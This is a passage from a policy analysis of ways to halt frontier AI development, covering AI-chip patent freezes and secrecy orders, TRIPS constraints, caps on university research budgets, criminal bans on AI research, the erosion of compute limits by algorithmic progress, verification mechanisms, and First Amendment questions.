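| The office grants a patent | The company and its licensees, wherever the patent applies | Anyone who reads the patent |
| The office publishes the application but refuses a patent | Anyone | Anyone who reads the application |
| The company keeps a trade secret | The company, and anyone who works it out honestly | Staff, contractors and rivals who successfully take the chip apart |
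| The government orders secrecy | The company, if it can avoid disclosing the circuit | People who already know, and officials |

Article 39 of TRIPS, in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement 3*, requires countries to protect commercially valuable trade secrets against breach of contract and other dishonest conduct if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Countries must also protect chip layouts for at least ten years, separately from any patent. After a freeze, a rival could therefore use the idea behind a circuit but could not simply copy the whole chip.

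More secrecy would make a wider halt harder to enforce. Scher points out that international nuclear inspectors routinely study published scientific papers for signs of forbidden work. Officials monitoring chip design could study patent applications the same way, but a freeze would give companies a reason to stop filing them.

### Refusing new patents and suspending old ones

Refusing new patents would affect only future inventions. Suspending existing ones would act faster, but it would help chipmakers that now have to avoid or license other people's inventions. Axios' *AI adds urgency to patent debate* (2024) reported that Google was in a Boston court fighting a claim that the processors behind its AI infringed patents. A suspension could have removed that obstacle.

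The United States has refused and revoked patents on nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it in weapons, and revoked any already granted, according to the NSA's *New Laws*. The present Atomic Energy Act limits the bar to weapons and provides "just compensation" for revoked patents. If an invention also has peaceful uses, the owner can hold a patent but cannot enforce it against use in atomic weapons.

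A law on AI chips would probably have to copy that rule about mixed uses, since few circuits are useful only for AI. Nvidia could then enforce a patent against a company that made gaming chips but not against one that made AI chips. Rivals would be free to use Nvidia's inventions in the market the law was supposed to hold back.

The United States built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads even though it barred patents on nuclear weapons. The bar prevented private owners from claiming rights over the weapons, while separate laws controlled nuclear materials and kept weapon designs secret. The bar is therefore a good precedent for the power to refuse patents, but it gives little reason to expect that refusing them would stop a technology.

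Another part of the Atomic Energy Act would be more useful in a halt. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy must report it within 180 days of realising it has that use, unless a patent application already describes it. Under a similar duty for AI chips, regulators would learn what designers had achieved even if companies stopped applying for patents, though this would still depend on companies reporting honestly.

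### Secrecy orders

The government can also withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the procedure, which dates from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publishing a private inventor's application might harm national security, defence agencies can inspect it. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent.

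An order lasts one year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. During a war or declared national emergency, it continues without annual renewal. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and any claim to compensation, and may face a fine or prison.

Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) calculates that an average of 6,115 secrecy orders were in force each year over a five-year period. The vast majority covered inventions by the government or its contractors, and private inventors received only about 15 new orders a year. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year result in a secrecy order. Ordering secrecy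 for 1% of applications would add 6,000 orders a year, nearly as many as are now in force.

The government could probably apply the Act to AI chip designs without a new law. The current list of technologies that prompt a review is classified, but Nestor describes one from 1971 that included solar generators and inflatable boats. The legal test is whether disclosure would harm national security, and officials already cite national security to justify export controls on AI chips.

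A strict order could delay a particular chip more than refusing a patent would. Nvidia must show its designs to TSMC, a foreign company, and would need a permit to do so under such an order. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes a milder type of order that allows wide use of the technical information and controls only disclosures that would amount to unlawful exports.

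But companies could avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents, which Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents* calls the only way to escape the risk. Publishing first would usually work too. American law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after they publish, and Nestor quotes a former director of the National Security Agency as saying that an inventor who had published in academic journals would have faced no secrecy order. Publication would also give the design to everyone else, including foreign chipmakers.

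Compensation could be a serious problem for the government. An inventor can claim it once the office would have been ready to grant the patent if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can go to court. A 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real". But large chip companies could afford to pursue their claims for years, and the losses from withholding a leading AI chip could run into billions of dollars.

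They could also challenge the orders as violations of free speech. American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor thinks the secrecy law as a whole may be constitutional, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order. But he thinks a private inventor might have a strong case against a particular order. Orders covering ordinary improvements to commercial chips would be much harder to defend than orders covering weapons.

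### The treaty obstacle

Article 27 of TRIPS requires countries to make patents available "in all fields of technology" and forbids them to discriminate between fields. Refusing patents on AI chips while granting them on other chips would directly conflict with this article. Suspending existing patents would conflict with the TRIPS rules on owners' rights and the 20-year minimum term. Owners must also be able to ask a court to review any decision to revoke a patent.

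Article 27 allows a country to refuse a patent if it must prevent commercial use of the invention to protect public order or morality, which includes protecting human life. It cannot use this exception merely because its own law bans that use. A government that believed more powerful AI chips could lead to human extinction might meet the test, but only if it also needed to keep those chips off the market. It could hardly argue that while letting Nvidia sell them. If it banned their sale, the exception would be much easier to justify, but refusing patents would then add little to the ban.

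A second exception, Article 73 in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement 8*, lets a country take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or trade in arms and military supplies, or take place during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The American bar on atomic weapons patents fits this exception easily. To use it for AI chips, a government would have to argue that it was controlling military supplies or that the race to build superintelligence had created an international emergency.

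Countries disagree about who decides whether such an argument is good enough. The *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2019) from the USTR, the American trade negotiations office, told the WTO that the exception is "self-judging", meaning each country decides for itself. In 2020 a WTO panel nevertheless examined Saudi Arabia's use of it in a dispute with Qatar. According to WITA, a Washington trade association, the panel accepted the exception for measures that kept a Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, but rejected it for a separate violation of criminal enforcement rules.

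That ruling would make a freeze on chip patents by a single country harder to defend, because the country would have to explain how refusing patents protected its security when companies could still make the chips. An international halt would face less difficulty, because its members could agree not to bring cases against one another. Article 73 also allows actions a country takes to meet its United Nations obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution could provide a legal basis.

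### Would companies invest less?

A freeze could still slow chip development indirectly by making new chips less profitable. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion designing a chip and to earn $1.5 billion from it before design costs. If imitators reduced those earnings to $900 million, the company would have no financial reason to design it. Investors might also put less money into chip research.

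The size of this effect depends on how much chipmakers rely on patents to deter imitators. Freilich (2023), in *Patents’ New Salience*, writes that owners almost never enforce or license the vast majority of patents, so others almost always ignore them. This finding covers patents in general, and a few valuable chip patents could still matter a great deal. What AI developers do with patents also suggests that patents are not essential to investment. *Who owns AI* (2020), a working paper from the research group GovAI, found that leading developers commonly collected patents while sharing their research openly. A commenter on *How to Troll for Good*, an essay about using intellectual property to govern AI, counted about 400 patents at DeepMind but said OpenAI did not seem to file any.

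AI chipmakers have protection besides patents. An imitator would need expensive design software, experienced engineers and space on TSMC's crowded production lines. By the time its chip was ready, the original designer might be selling a much faster one. Nvidia's customers would need its next chip whether or not a patent protected it. A freeze would therefore probably reduce the largest companies' investment only slightly.

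Small designers could lose more. Nestor describes a familiar problem for inventors, who often have to explain an idea before a buyer will pay for it. Without legal protection, the explanation gives the idea away. Under a freeze, a start-up that hoped to license a new circuit to Nvidia would be in a weak position, while Nvidia could still profit from its own designs by manufacturing them.

If bad patents hold back AI research, refusing to grant them might even speed it up. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Google's patent on dropout, a common training technique, would let it stop anyone else from using the technique until 2032. Google's general counsel has opposed changes that would make patents harder to challenge, according to ABA Journal's *Proposed patent reforms will harm AI innovation, Google GC says*.

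### Using patents to block chips

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that activists could patent dangerous techniques and refuse to let developers use them. It gives the example of Flash Attention, a method that makes language models run faster on existing chips. The essay argues that if an activist had patented it, AI would have been less profitable and attracted fewer researchers.

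The essay acknowledges that patents expire after 20 years and may not apply to academic research. A commenter on *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, who works on AI and holds several software patents, raises two further difficulties. Developers may avoid a patent by making a small change, and a patent owner cannot easily tell which methods a company uses in private. An answer to *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* gives an example of the first. Google patented the Transformer, but only in a form with two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. OpenAI's GPT-2 used only a decoder, so the patent did not cover it. One participant in the discussion of *Patent Trolling to Save the World* concluded that the plan would not work against AI risk because AI companies are secretive.

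Secrecy is less of an obstacle with chips, because a patent owner can buy one and take it apart. International law also protects chip patents more strongly than most. TRIPS lets governments authorise others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, but for semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. A government might still decide that refusing every licence was anti-competitive, and a court might award the activists money without stopping production.

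The activists would also have to invent something essential to the next generation of AI chips, and apply for a patent before Nvidia or anyone else thought of it. They would then have to publish a description that engineers could follow, including those in countries where the activists had no patent.

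## Capping university research budgets

A cap on university research budgets would act earlier than a patent freeze, which would take effect only after somebody had invented a better chip. The cap would leave researchers without the staff and equipment to invent one. It could also cover research on AI models and robots.

No bill, treaty draft or named campaigner appears to propose capping university research budgets as a way to halt AI. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentions no such limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research by topic, as narrowly as possible, so that work on safe, specialised AI could continue. Villasenor's criticism of a moratorium, published by Brookings, does not discuss budget caps. A cap therefore mainly illustrates how far a complete halt might have to reach.

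Recent American cuts to university science have had motives other than slowing AI. Inside Higher Ed reported that President Trump's proposed budget for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, would shrink many programmes but keep AI funding level. The AAUP, a professors' union, complains that a White House plan would take research money from universities and give it to AI and private companies.

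### What each measure would reach

American universities spent $117.6 billion on research and development in the 2024 financial year, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds*, a table from NCSES, the government's science statistics centre. They spent $4 billion of this on computer science and $19.3 billion on engineering, including $4.4 billion on electrical and electronic engineering, the field closest to chip design.

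Suppose a computer science department spends $100 million a year on research, funded by the same mix of sources as the field as a whole. The federal government supplies $66 million, the university $22 million, companies $5 million, and state and local governments $2 million. Charities and other sources supply the rest.

| Measure | Money it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on how researchers use federal grants | $66 million | The same research with anyone else's money |
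| Condition on every university that takes federal grants | All $100 million | Universities that give up federal money |
| Halving the NSF's computing grants | $11.5 million | Other agencies' grants and all private money |
| Cap on all university spending | All $100 million | Companies, and institutes outside the university |

Federal grants already come with conditions, and the government could add one that forbids certain AI research. If it covered only the work the grant pays for, a professor could still do the forbidden research with a company's money. A broader condition would cover the whole institution, as the safety guidelines that followed the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments do. An institution that takes money for recombinant DNA research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, must apply the guidelines to its privately funded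 experiments too. *To Do* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, proposed a similar rule that would bar any university with federal funding from accepting Chinese research money.

The courts might limit a broad funding condition. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that shut out military recruiters. But in 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A university could use the second case to defend privately funded AI research if it persuaded judges that the research counts as speech.

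Cutting an agency's budget is a less targeted method. NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* shows that the Defense Department funded $1.15 billion of university computer science R&D in 2024 and the NSF funded $0.91 billion. Halving the NSF's contribution would remove less than an eighth of the field's total funding. Congress would also have to agree. Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ of Trump science cuts* reports that the administration proposed halving the NSF's whole budget to $4.8 billion for 2026–27, after Congress had rejected similar cuts the year before.

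Agencies can also cap part of each grant. According to the AAU, an association of leading research universities, four agencies proposed to limit payments for overheads, such as laboratory operations and data storage, to 15% of direct costs. If a university's agreed rate were 50%, a project with $1 million in direct costs would bring in $1.15 million instead of $1.5 million, a cut of 23%. A cap like this affects cancer research as much as AI research. Fortune (2025) reported that 22 state attorneys general sued over the NIH's version and won a temporary order blocking it in their states.

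A cap on all spending would require a new law and much better accounts. Villasenor warned that the government had no easy way to list the institutions it would have to ask about forbidden work, but it can identify universities through NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025), which covers every American institution that reports at least $150,000 a year in research spending. However, the survey's published table sorts spending by academic field and has no line for AI, AI chips or robotics. A medical school that trained a model to read scans could record the work as health research. A company could also lend a department computers instead of giving it money, unless the cap counted the computers' value.

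### Where the leading models come from

Even a perfectly enforced cap would miss most of the work that supporters of a halt fear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. Epoch AI chose the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or frequent citation. The list is therefore incomplete, but industry's lead is too large for that to change the conclusion.

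University budgets are also tiny compared with those of the leading companies. The entire $4 billion that American universities spent on computer science research would have bought about 130,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each, leaving nothing for salaries, buildings or electricity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

Universities produced about 85% of the world's AI publications in 2023, according to the previous edition of the Stanford index. A cap would hold back their work on more efficient algorithms, new kinds of chip and experimental robots. Small groups can do much of this work without a huge data centre. An American cap would not affect universities in China, which now leads the world in AI publications and citations.

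A dollar cap would also be a poor limit on computing. If Congress froze university budgets and chips kept improving at their recent rate, the same hardware budget would buy about seven times as much computing after five years. The freeze would affect hiring more than computing. University spending on computer science grew by 9.4% in 2024, and if that rate would otherwise have continued, a five-year freeze would leave budgets 36% lower than without it.

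### Britain after the Lighthill report

In the 1970s British AI researchers lost much of their funding without any law against their work. The Science Research Council, a public funder, had helped pay for Edinburgh University's AI department in the 1960s. By the early 1970s it worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review British AI research. Howe, who led a research group at Edinburgh at the time, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council also wanted the review because it had heard about serious disagreements among Edinburgh's senior staff.

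Lighthill's report appeared early in 1973. It supported AI for automation and for simulating the brain but was highly critical of basic research on robots and language. By that year, researchers at Edinburgh had built Freddy II, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. An overview of the *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes an almost decade-long collapse of confidence among British academics and at the council.

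Edinburgh reorganised its AI groups into a single small department and a separate unit for Donald Michie, who had founded AI research there. The department's later recovery is the best measure of the damage. It grew quickly from four academic staff to 15 after the government launched the Alvey programme in 1983 to pay for joint computing projects between companies and universities.

Some research continued through the decade of reduced funding. At Edinburgh, David Warren designed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Britain set up Alvey partly in response to that project, so the shrunken department indirectly helped restore funding. Howe gives more credit for the renewed funding to the commercial success of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions.

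Britain's experience suggests that a public funder can hold back a field for about ten years if universities do most of the work and have few other sources of money. Neither condition still holds for AI. A university could also move some of its work into a separate organisation with its own accounts. In 1983 Edinburgh set up a separate non-profit institute for applied AI, which went on to employ about 20 technical staff and cover its own costs.

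### The gain-of-function pause

The American pause on gain-of-function research was narrower and more deliberate. Such research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might start. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It also asked scientists already doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily.

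Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that ten of them had received exceptions. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government introduced a process for reviewing such projects individually.

This precedent is encouraging for people who fear, as Matthew Barnett did in the 2023 debate, that a temporary halt would become permanent. Officials tied the pause to a review and lifted it once they had a replacement policy. The Sanders–Casar pause would similarly last until a new department had written its rules.

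The pause probably worked as well as it did because the NIH was the main funder of this kind of virology. Companies had little reason to fund research that made influenza more dangerous, so a scientist who lost a federal grant had few alternatives. An AI researcher who lost one could join a company with far more computing power than any university. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan controls on privately funded gain-of-function research also, and to write grant terms under which an institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

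### Withholding money and forbidding work

A funding stop is easier to carry out than a criminal ban on research. An agency can turn down an application without proving to a jury that the applicant did anything wrong. Researchers have no general right to a grant, so they would also find it harder to challenge the decision as a restriction on free speech. Because the work stays legal, researchers who find other money have little reason to hide what they are doing. Belrose warns in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would push research underground, and a funding stop partly avoids this danger.

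A company could hire a whole university group that lost its funding and continue its experiments the following week. A legal prohibition would still apply to the group at the company. A funding stop could also make a later prohibition harder to enforce. Scher classes researchers as high-risk if their legal work resembles banned research or if they have the expertise and resources to carry it out. Grant applications would identify many of these people and describe their work. If they moved to private laboratories, officials would lose that information unless the law required companies to provide it.

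Another weakness of a cap on total spending is that it applies regardless of what researchers study. To save money, a department could keep its work on more powerful models, which companies might help fund, and close a group that studies how those models fail. Grant conditions can target specific topics, but someone then has to decide which ones are dangerous.

A later government could reverse a funding stop with a single budget, but the staff may have left by then. Even the threat of cuts can do harm. Experts quoted by Times Higher Education expect renewed uncertainty to damage American universities even if Congress rejects the latest proposals.

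### The cost to safety research, and the case for universities

Legislators could exempt safety research from a cap, but it would be hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. A method for finding out why a model makes mistakes can also help its developer build a better model. Without an exemption, fewer people might work on AI safety during the extra time a halt could provide.

The government would also need independent experts to run a halt. Both the Sanders–Casar bill and the British draft depend on expert advice. If universities could not employ such people, regulators would have to recruit many of them from the companies they regulate. Outside scrutiny is already difficult. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which Stanford HAI says limits researchers' ability to check safety claims.

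Some researchers would probably leave the country. Fortune quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that many scientists in the United States were looking for a "Plan B" after the cuts of early 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The number had therefore already dropped by about 45% before the latest fall, so the recent cuts can explain only part of the decline. Controls on emigration could keep people in the country, but would restrict their freedom much more.

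Some university researchers would respond to a cap by joining AI companies. In the short term, this could speed up the most advanced work by making skilled researchers cheaper and easier for the leading companies to hire.

Defenders of university research would reply that the count of one notable model out of 95 greatly understates its importance. Universities train most of AI companies' researchers and develop ideas that companies later use. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Big Beautiful Blunder on AI* points out that academics worked on deep neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades while many people dismissed the idea. Industry adopted it on a large scale only about ten years ago. More recently, researchers mainly at Stanford developed Flash Attention, the method for running language models faster that one essayist wished an activist had patented.

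This is a good argument against neglecting universities, and a cap might eventually slow AI by more than their share of models would imply. But the effect would come late, because a doctorate in the United States usually takes five years or more. If a cap began in 2027 by admitting fewer students, it would reduce the number of new graduates mainly from the early 2030s. That could matter in a 30-year halt, as Yudkowsky wanted, but it would do little about the unreleased models that worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now.

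The history of neural networks also shows how hard it would be to cap funding for only the dangerous topics. An official reviewing grants in 1990 would have had little reason to expect neural networks to matter most. Only a cut to all of computer science would reliably have held them back, and it would have held back the rest of the field too.

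## Making research itself illegal

A ban on research would still apply to people who moved from a university to a company, unlike a cap on university budgets. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would require governments to outlaw some AI research as well as limit chips and training runs. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt last, because better methods would gradually make the limits on hardware useless.

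### How better methods wear away a compute limit

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes *C* FLOP to train today would then take this much after *t* years:

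*C* ÷ 3^*t*

Four years of progress would reduce the compute needed to train such a model by a factor of 81, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. About two months later, the requirement would drop below 10²² FLOP, and anyone could train one without telling the authorities.

The hardware limit would weaken in the same way. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 18 days.

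Regulators could respond by lowering both limits every year. But in *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) points out that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A research ban would restrict thousands of specialists but might spare everyone else from having their computers monitored.

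### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a fall of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers have since made large gains from later stages of training.

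Newer estimates differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several measurements and stays close to threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold.

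MIRI's figures describe how few resources a developer needs to reach a level of ability that another developer has already reached. A developer who is catching up can often train on a stronger model's outputs, so this progress might slow if a halt kept anyone from building stronger models. Epoch AI also warns that such estimates depend on a handful of models for each level of ability.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress. Ho and colleagues' work implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Even with estimates from other research added, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the remaining gain seems to come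 from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

Epoch AI calculates from these results that efficiency rose 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, which is between the agreement's two limits. But the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure assumes the pattern continues at 100,000 times that scale.

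The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a compute limit would hold by itself.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | What takes 10²⁴ FLOP today takes, after four years | Time until it takes 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Epoch AI, from Gundlach and colleagues | 4 × 10²² | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²⁰ | 2 years |
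| 20-fold | MIRI | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 years |

MIRI forecast only one year, so the four-year figure in the last row is an extrapolation. Even at the slowest rate, the limit would fail within six years, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At the threefold rate, a halt of a year or two would end about two years before the limit failed, so governments could probably manage without a research ban. Barnett, however, thinks they would need some restrictions on research for any halt longer than a few months.

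Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from Ho and colleagues that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If another invention of that size arrived during a halt, the model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after about two years and five months.

The figure of 7.2 may be too low. Ho and colleagues give a range from about 3 to 46, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 for training runs of the size common in 2017. A more recent jump came in 2024, when OpenAI trained a model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this improved results on maths and science tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. Regulators could plan for steady progress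 by lowering the limits on a schedule, but they would have little warning of a jump.

A compute limit might also slow the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new methods help only in ever larger runs. AI would then stop improving some time after compute stopped growing. But the paper suggests that researchers under a lasting limit might try to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

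### Experiments that need few chips

Much of this research needs little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each one's original experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of them with fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The team that invented the Transformer trained its models on one machine with eight much older Nvidia chips.

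Nine of the 36 used negligible total compute. Many of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so showing that they worked didn't require training a whole model.

These experiments would fit within the agreement's unmonitored limits of 16 H100s and 10²² FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small. A halt that controlled only hardware would therefore leave at least half of this kind of research almost unaffected.

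The finding has limits. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, many later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep growing at their recent rate, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap could slow research considerably. But researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less compute and look for ideas they could test with little of it.

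### What the law would forbid

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions would cover the chip research described earlier, better ways to train general-purpose AI, and ways to spread a large training run over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

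An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research.

Article VIII of MIRI's earlier draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much broader. It would restrict improvements to the methods behind leading models if they made AI more capable or efficient, and research into any form of AI other than machine learning. The concern is that these other forms might need so little compute that chip limits would offer no protection.

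The narrower wording would protect more useful work, but officials would have to judge in advance whether a result will matter for general-purpose AI. Google's researchers presented the Transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so an official could reasonably have classed it as a permitted application. Flash Attention, the method for running language models faster, would also help a model that reads medical records. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

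Training data, which Beren considers the main source of software progress, would be even harder to regulate. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use, or which subjects it may cover, but says improvements in data may be hard to define. A company that removed errors from a collection of scientific papers could be improving a specialised research tool, a general-purpose model or both.

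The division could move the boundary as research developed. It would need this power to deal with new methods, but a scientist could begin a legal project and learn a year later that it had become a crime. Researchers might also discover something forbidden by accident, so Scher and colleagues propose that each government set up a secure system for reporting such discoveries.

Governments would set their own penalties, in proportion to the offence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at everyone else's expense. Their proposal would start with milder restrictions on funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in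 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to make them less likely to help other countries build weapons.

### Checking that the research has stopped

The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on how broad the ban is. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could realistically track the companies' technical staff closely, but not everyone with basic knowledge of AI.

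Scher considers three kinds of violator in the 2026 paper on verification. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. A well-known AI company that generally obeys the law might continue some banned work. Rogue academics or other small groups might carry on out of conviction, but they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

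The paper's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups.

| What they target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing researchers, international search warrants |
| Organisations known to do related work | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, approval of research plans in advance |
| Chips known to inspectors | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what models write, allowing only approved models |
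| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research, keeping algorithms and data secret |

Several of these measures have precedents. America's financial markets regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but none has ever done so. Governments might likewise hesitate to use their strongest powers to inspect AI research.

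Scher's other mechanisms are weaker. They include lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to screen people reliably, and signed statements from employees, which would do little against a skilled violator. They also include the monitoring of chip design software discussed earlier. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression.

Even an imperfect ban could have a large effect. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and companies would obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. At today's rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given model falls 100-fold in 4.2 years. If effort fell to 10% and efficiency gains slowed in proportion, that would take 42 years. Starting from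 the tenfold rate, it would take 20 years instead of two.

Progress might not slow in proportion to the number of researchers who stopped. Those who continued might be unusually talented, or a government might give them generous resources. But they would have to work in secret and could not learn much from one another.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Their owners could use them to test new methods and to run AI models that help with the research. But to train a very large model, they might need chips in a monitored data centre, where inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods. This safeguard would work only while a dangerous model needed more chips than the secret site had.

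Military research would be hard to check even if nobody was breaking the rules. Barnett points out that a country that bars inspectors from its military data centres may also refuse to show them its classified AI research. Its rivals would then be unable to confirm that it had no forbidden project.

### Free speech in American courts

In the United States, a research ban would face a constitutional obstacle that chip limits mostly avoid. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have extended some of that protection to computer code.

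The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued, arguing that the rules prevented him from teaching and publishing his work. A district court agreed in 1996, and so did a federal appeals court in 1999.

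According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the appeals court protected code that people write and read, but not the version that only a machine reads. The Supreme Court never considered the case, and the paper does not treat the ruling as binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) quotes the appeals court in his case, which concluded that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

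Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train AI, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, because nobody uses them to communicate ideas. Hardware falls outside the First Amendment. Congress could therefore limit chips or control the release of weights with much less legal risk than it could ban a paper about a better training method. University research would have the strongest protection, while courts might give commercial research less.

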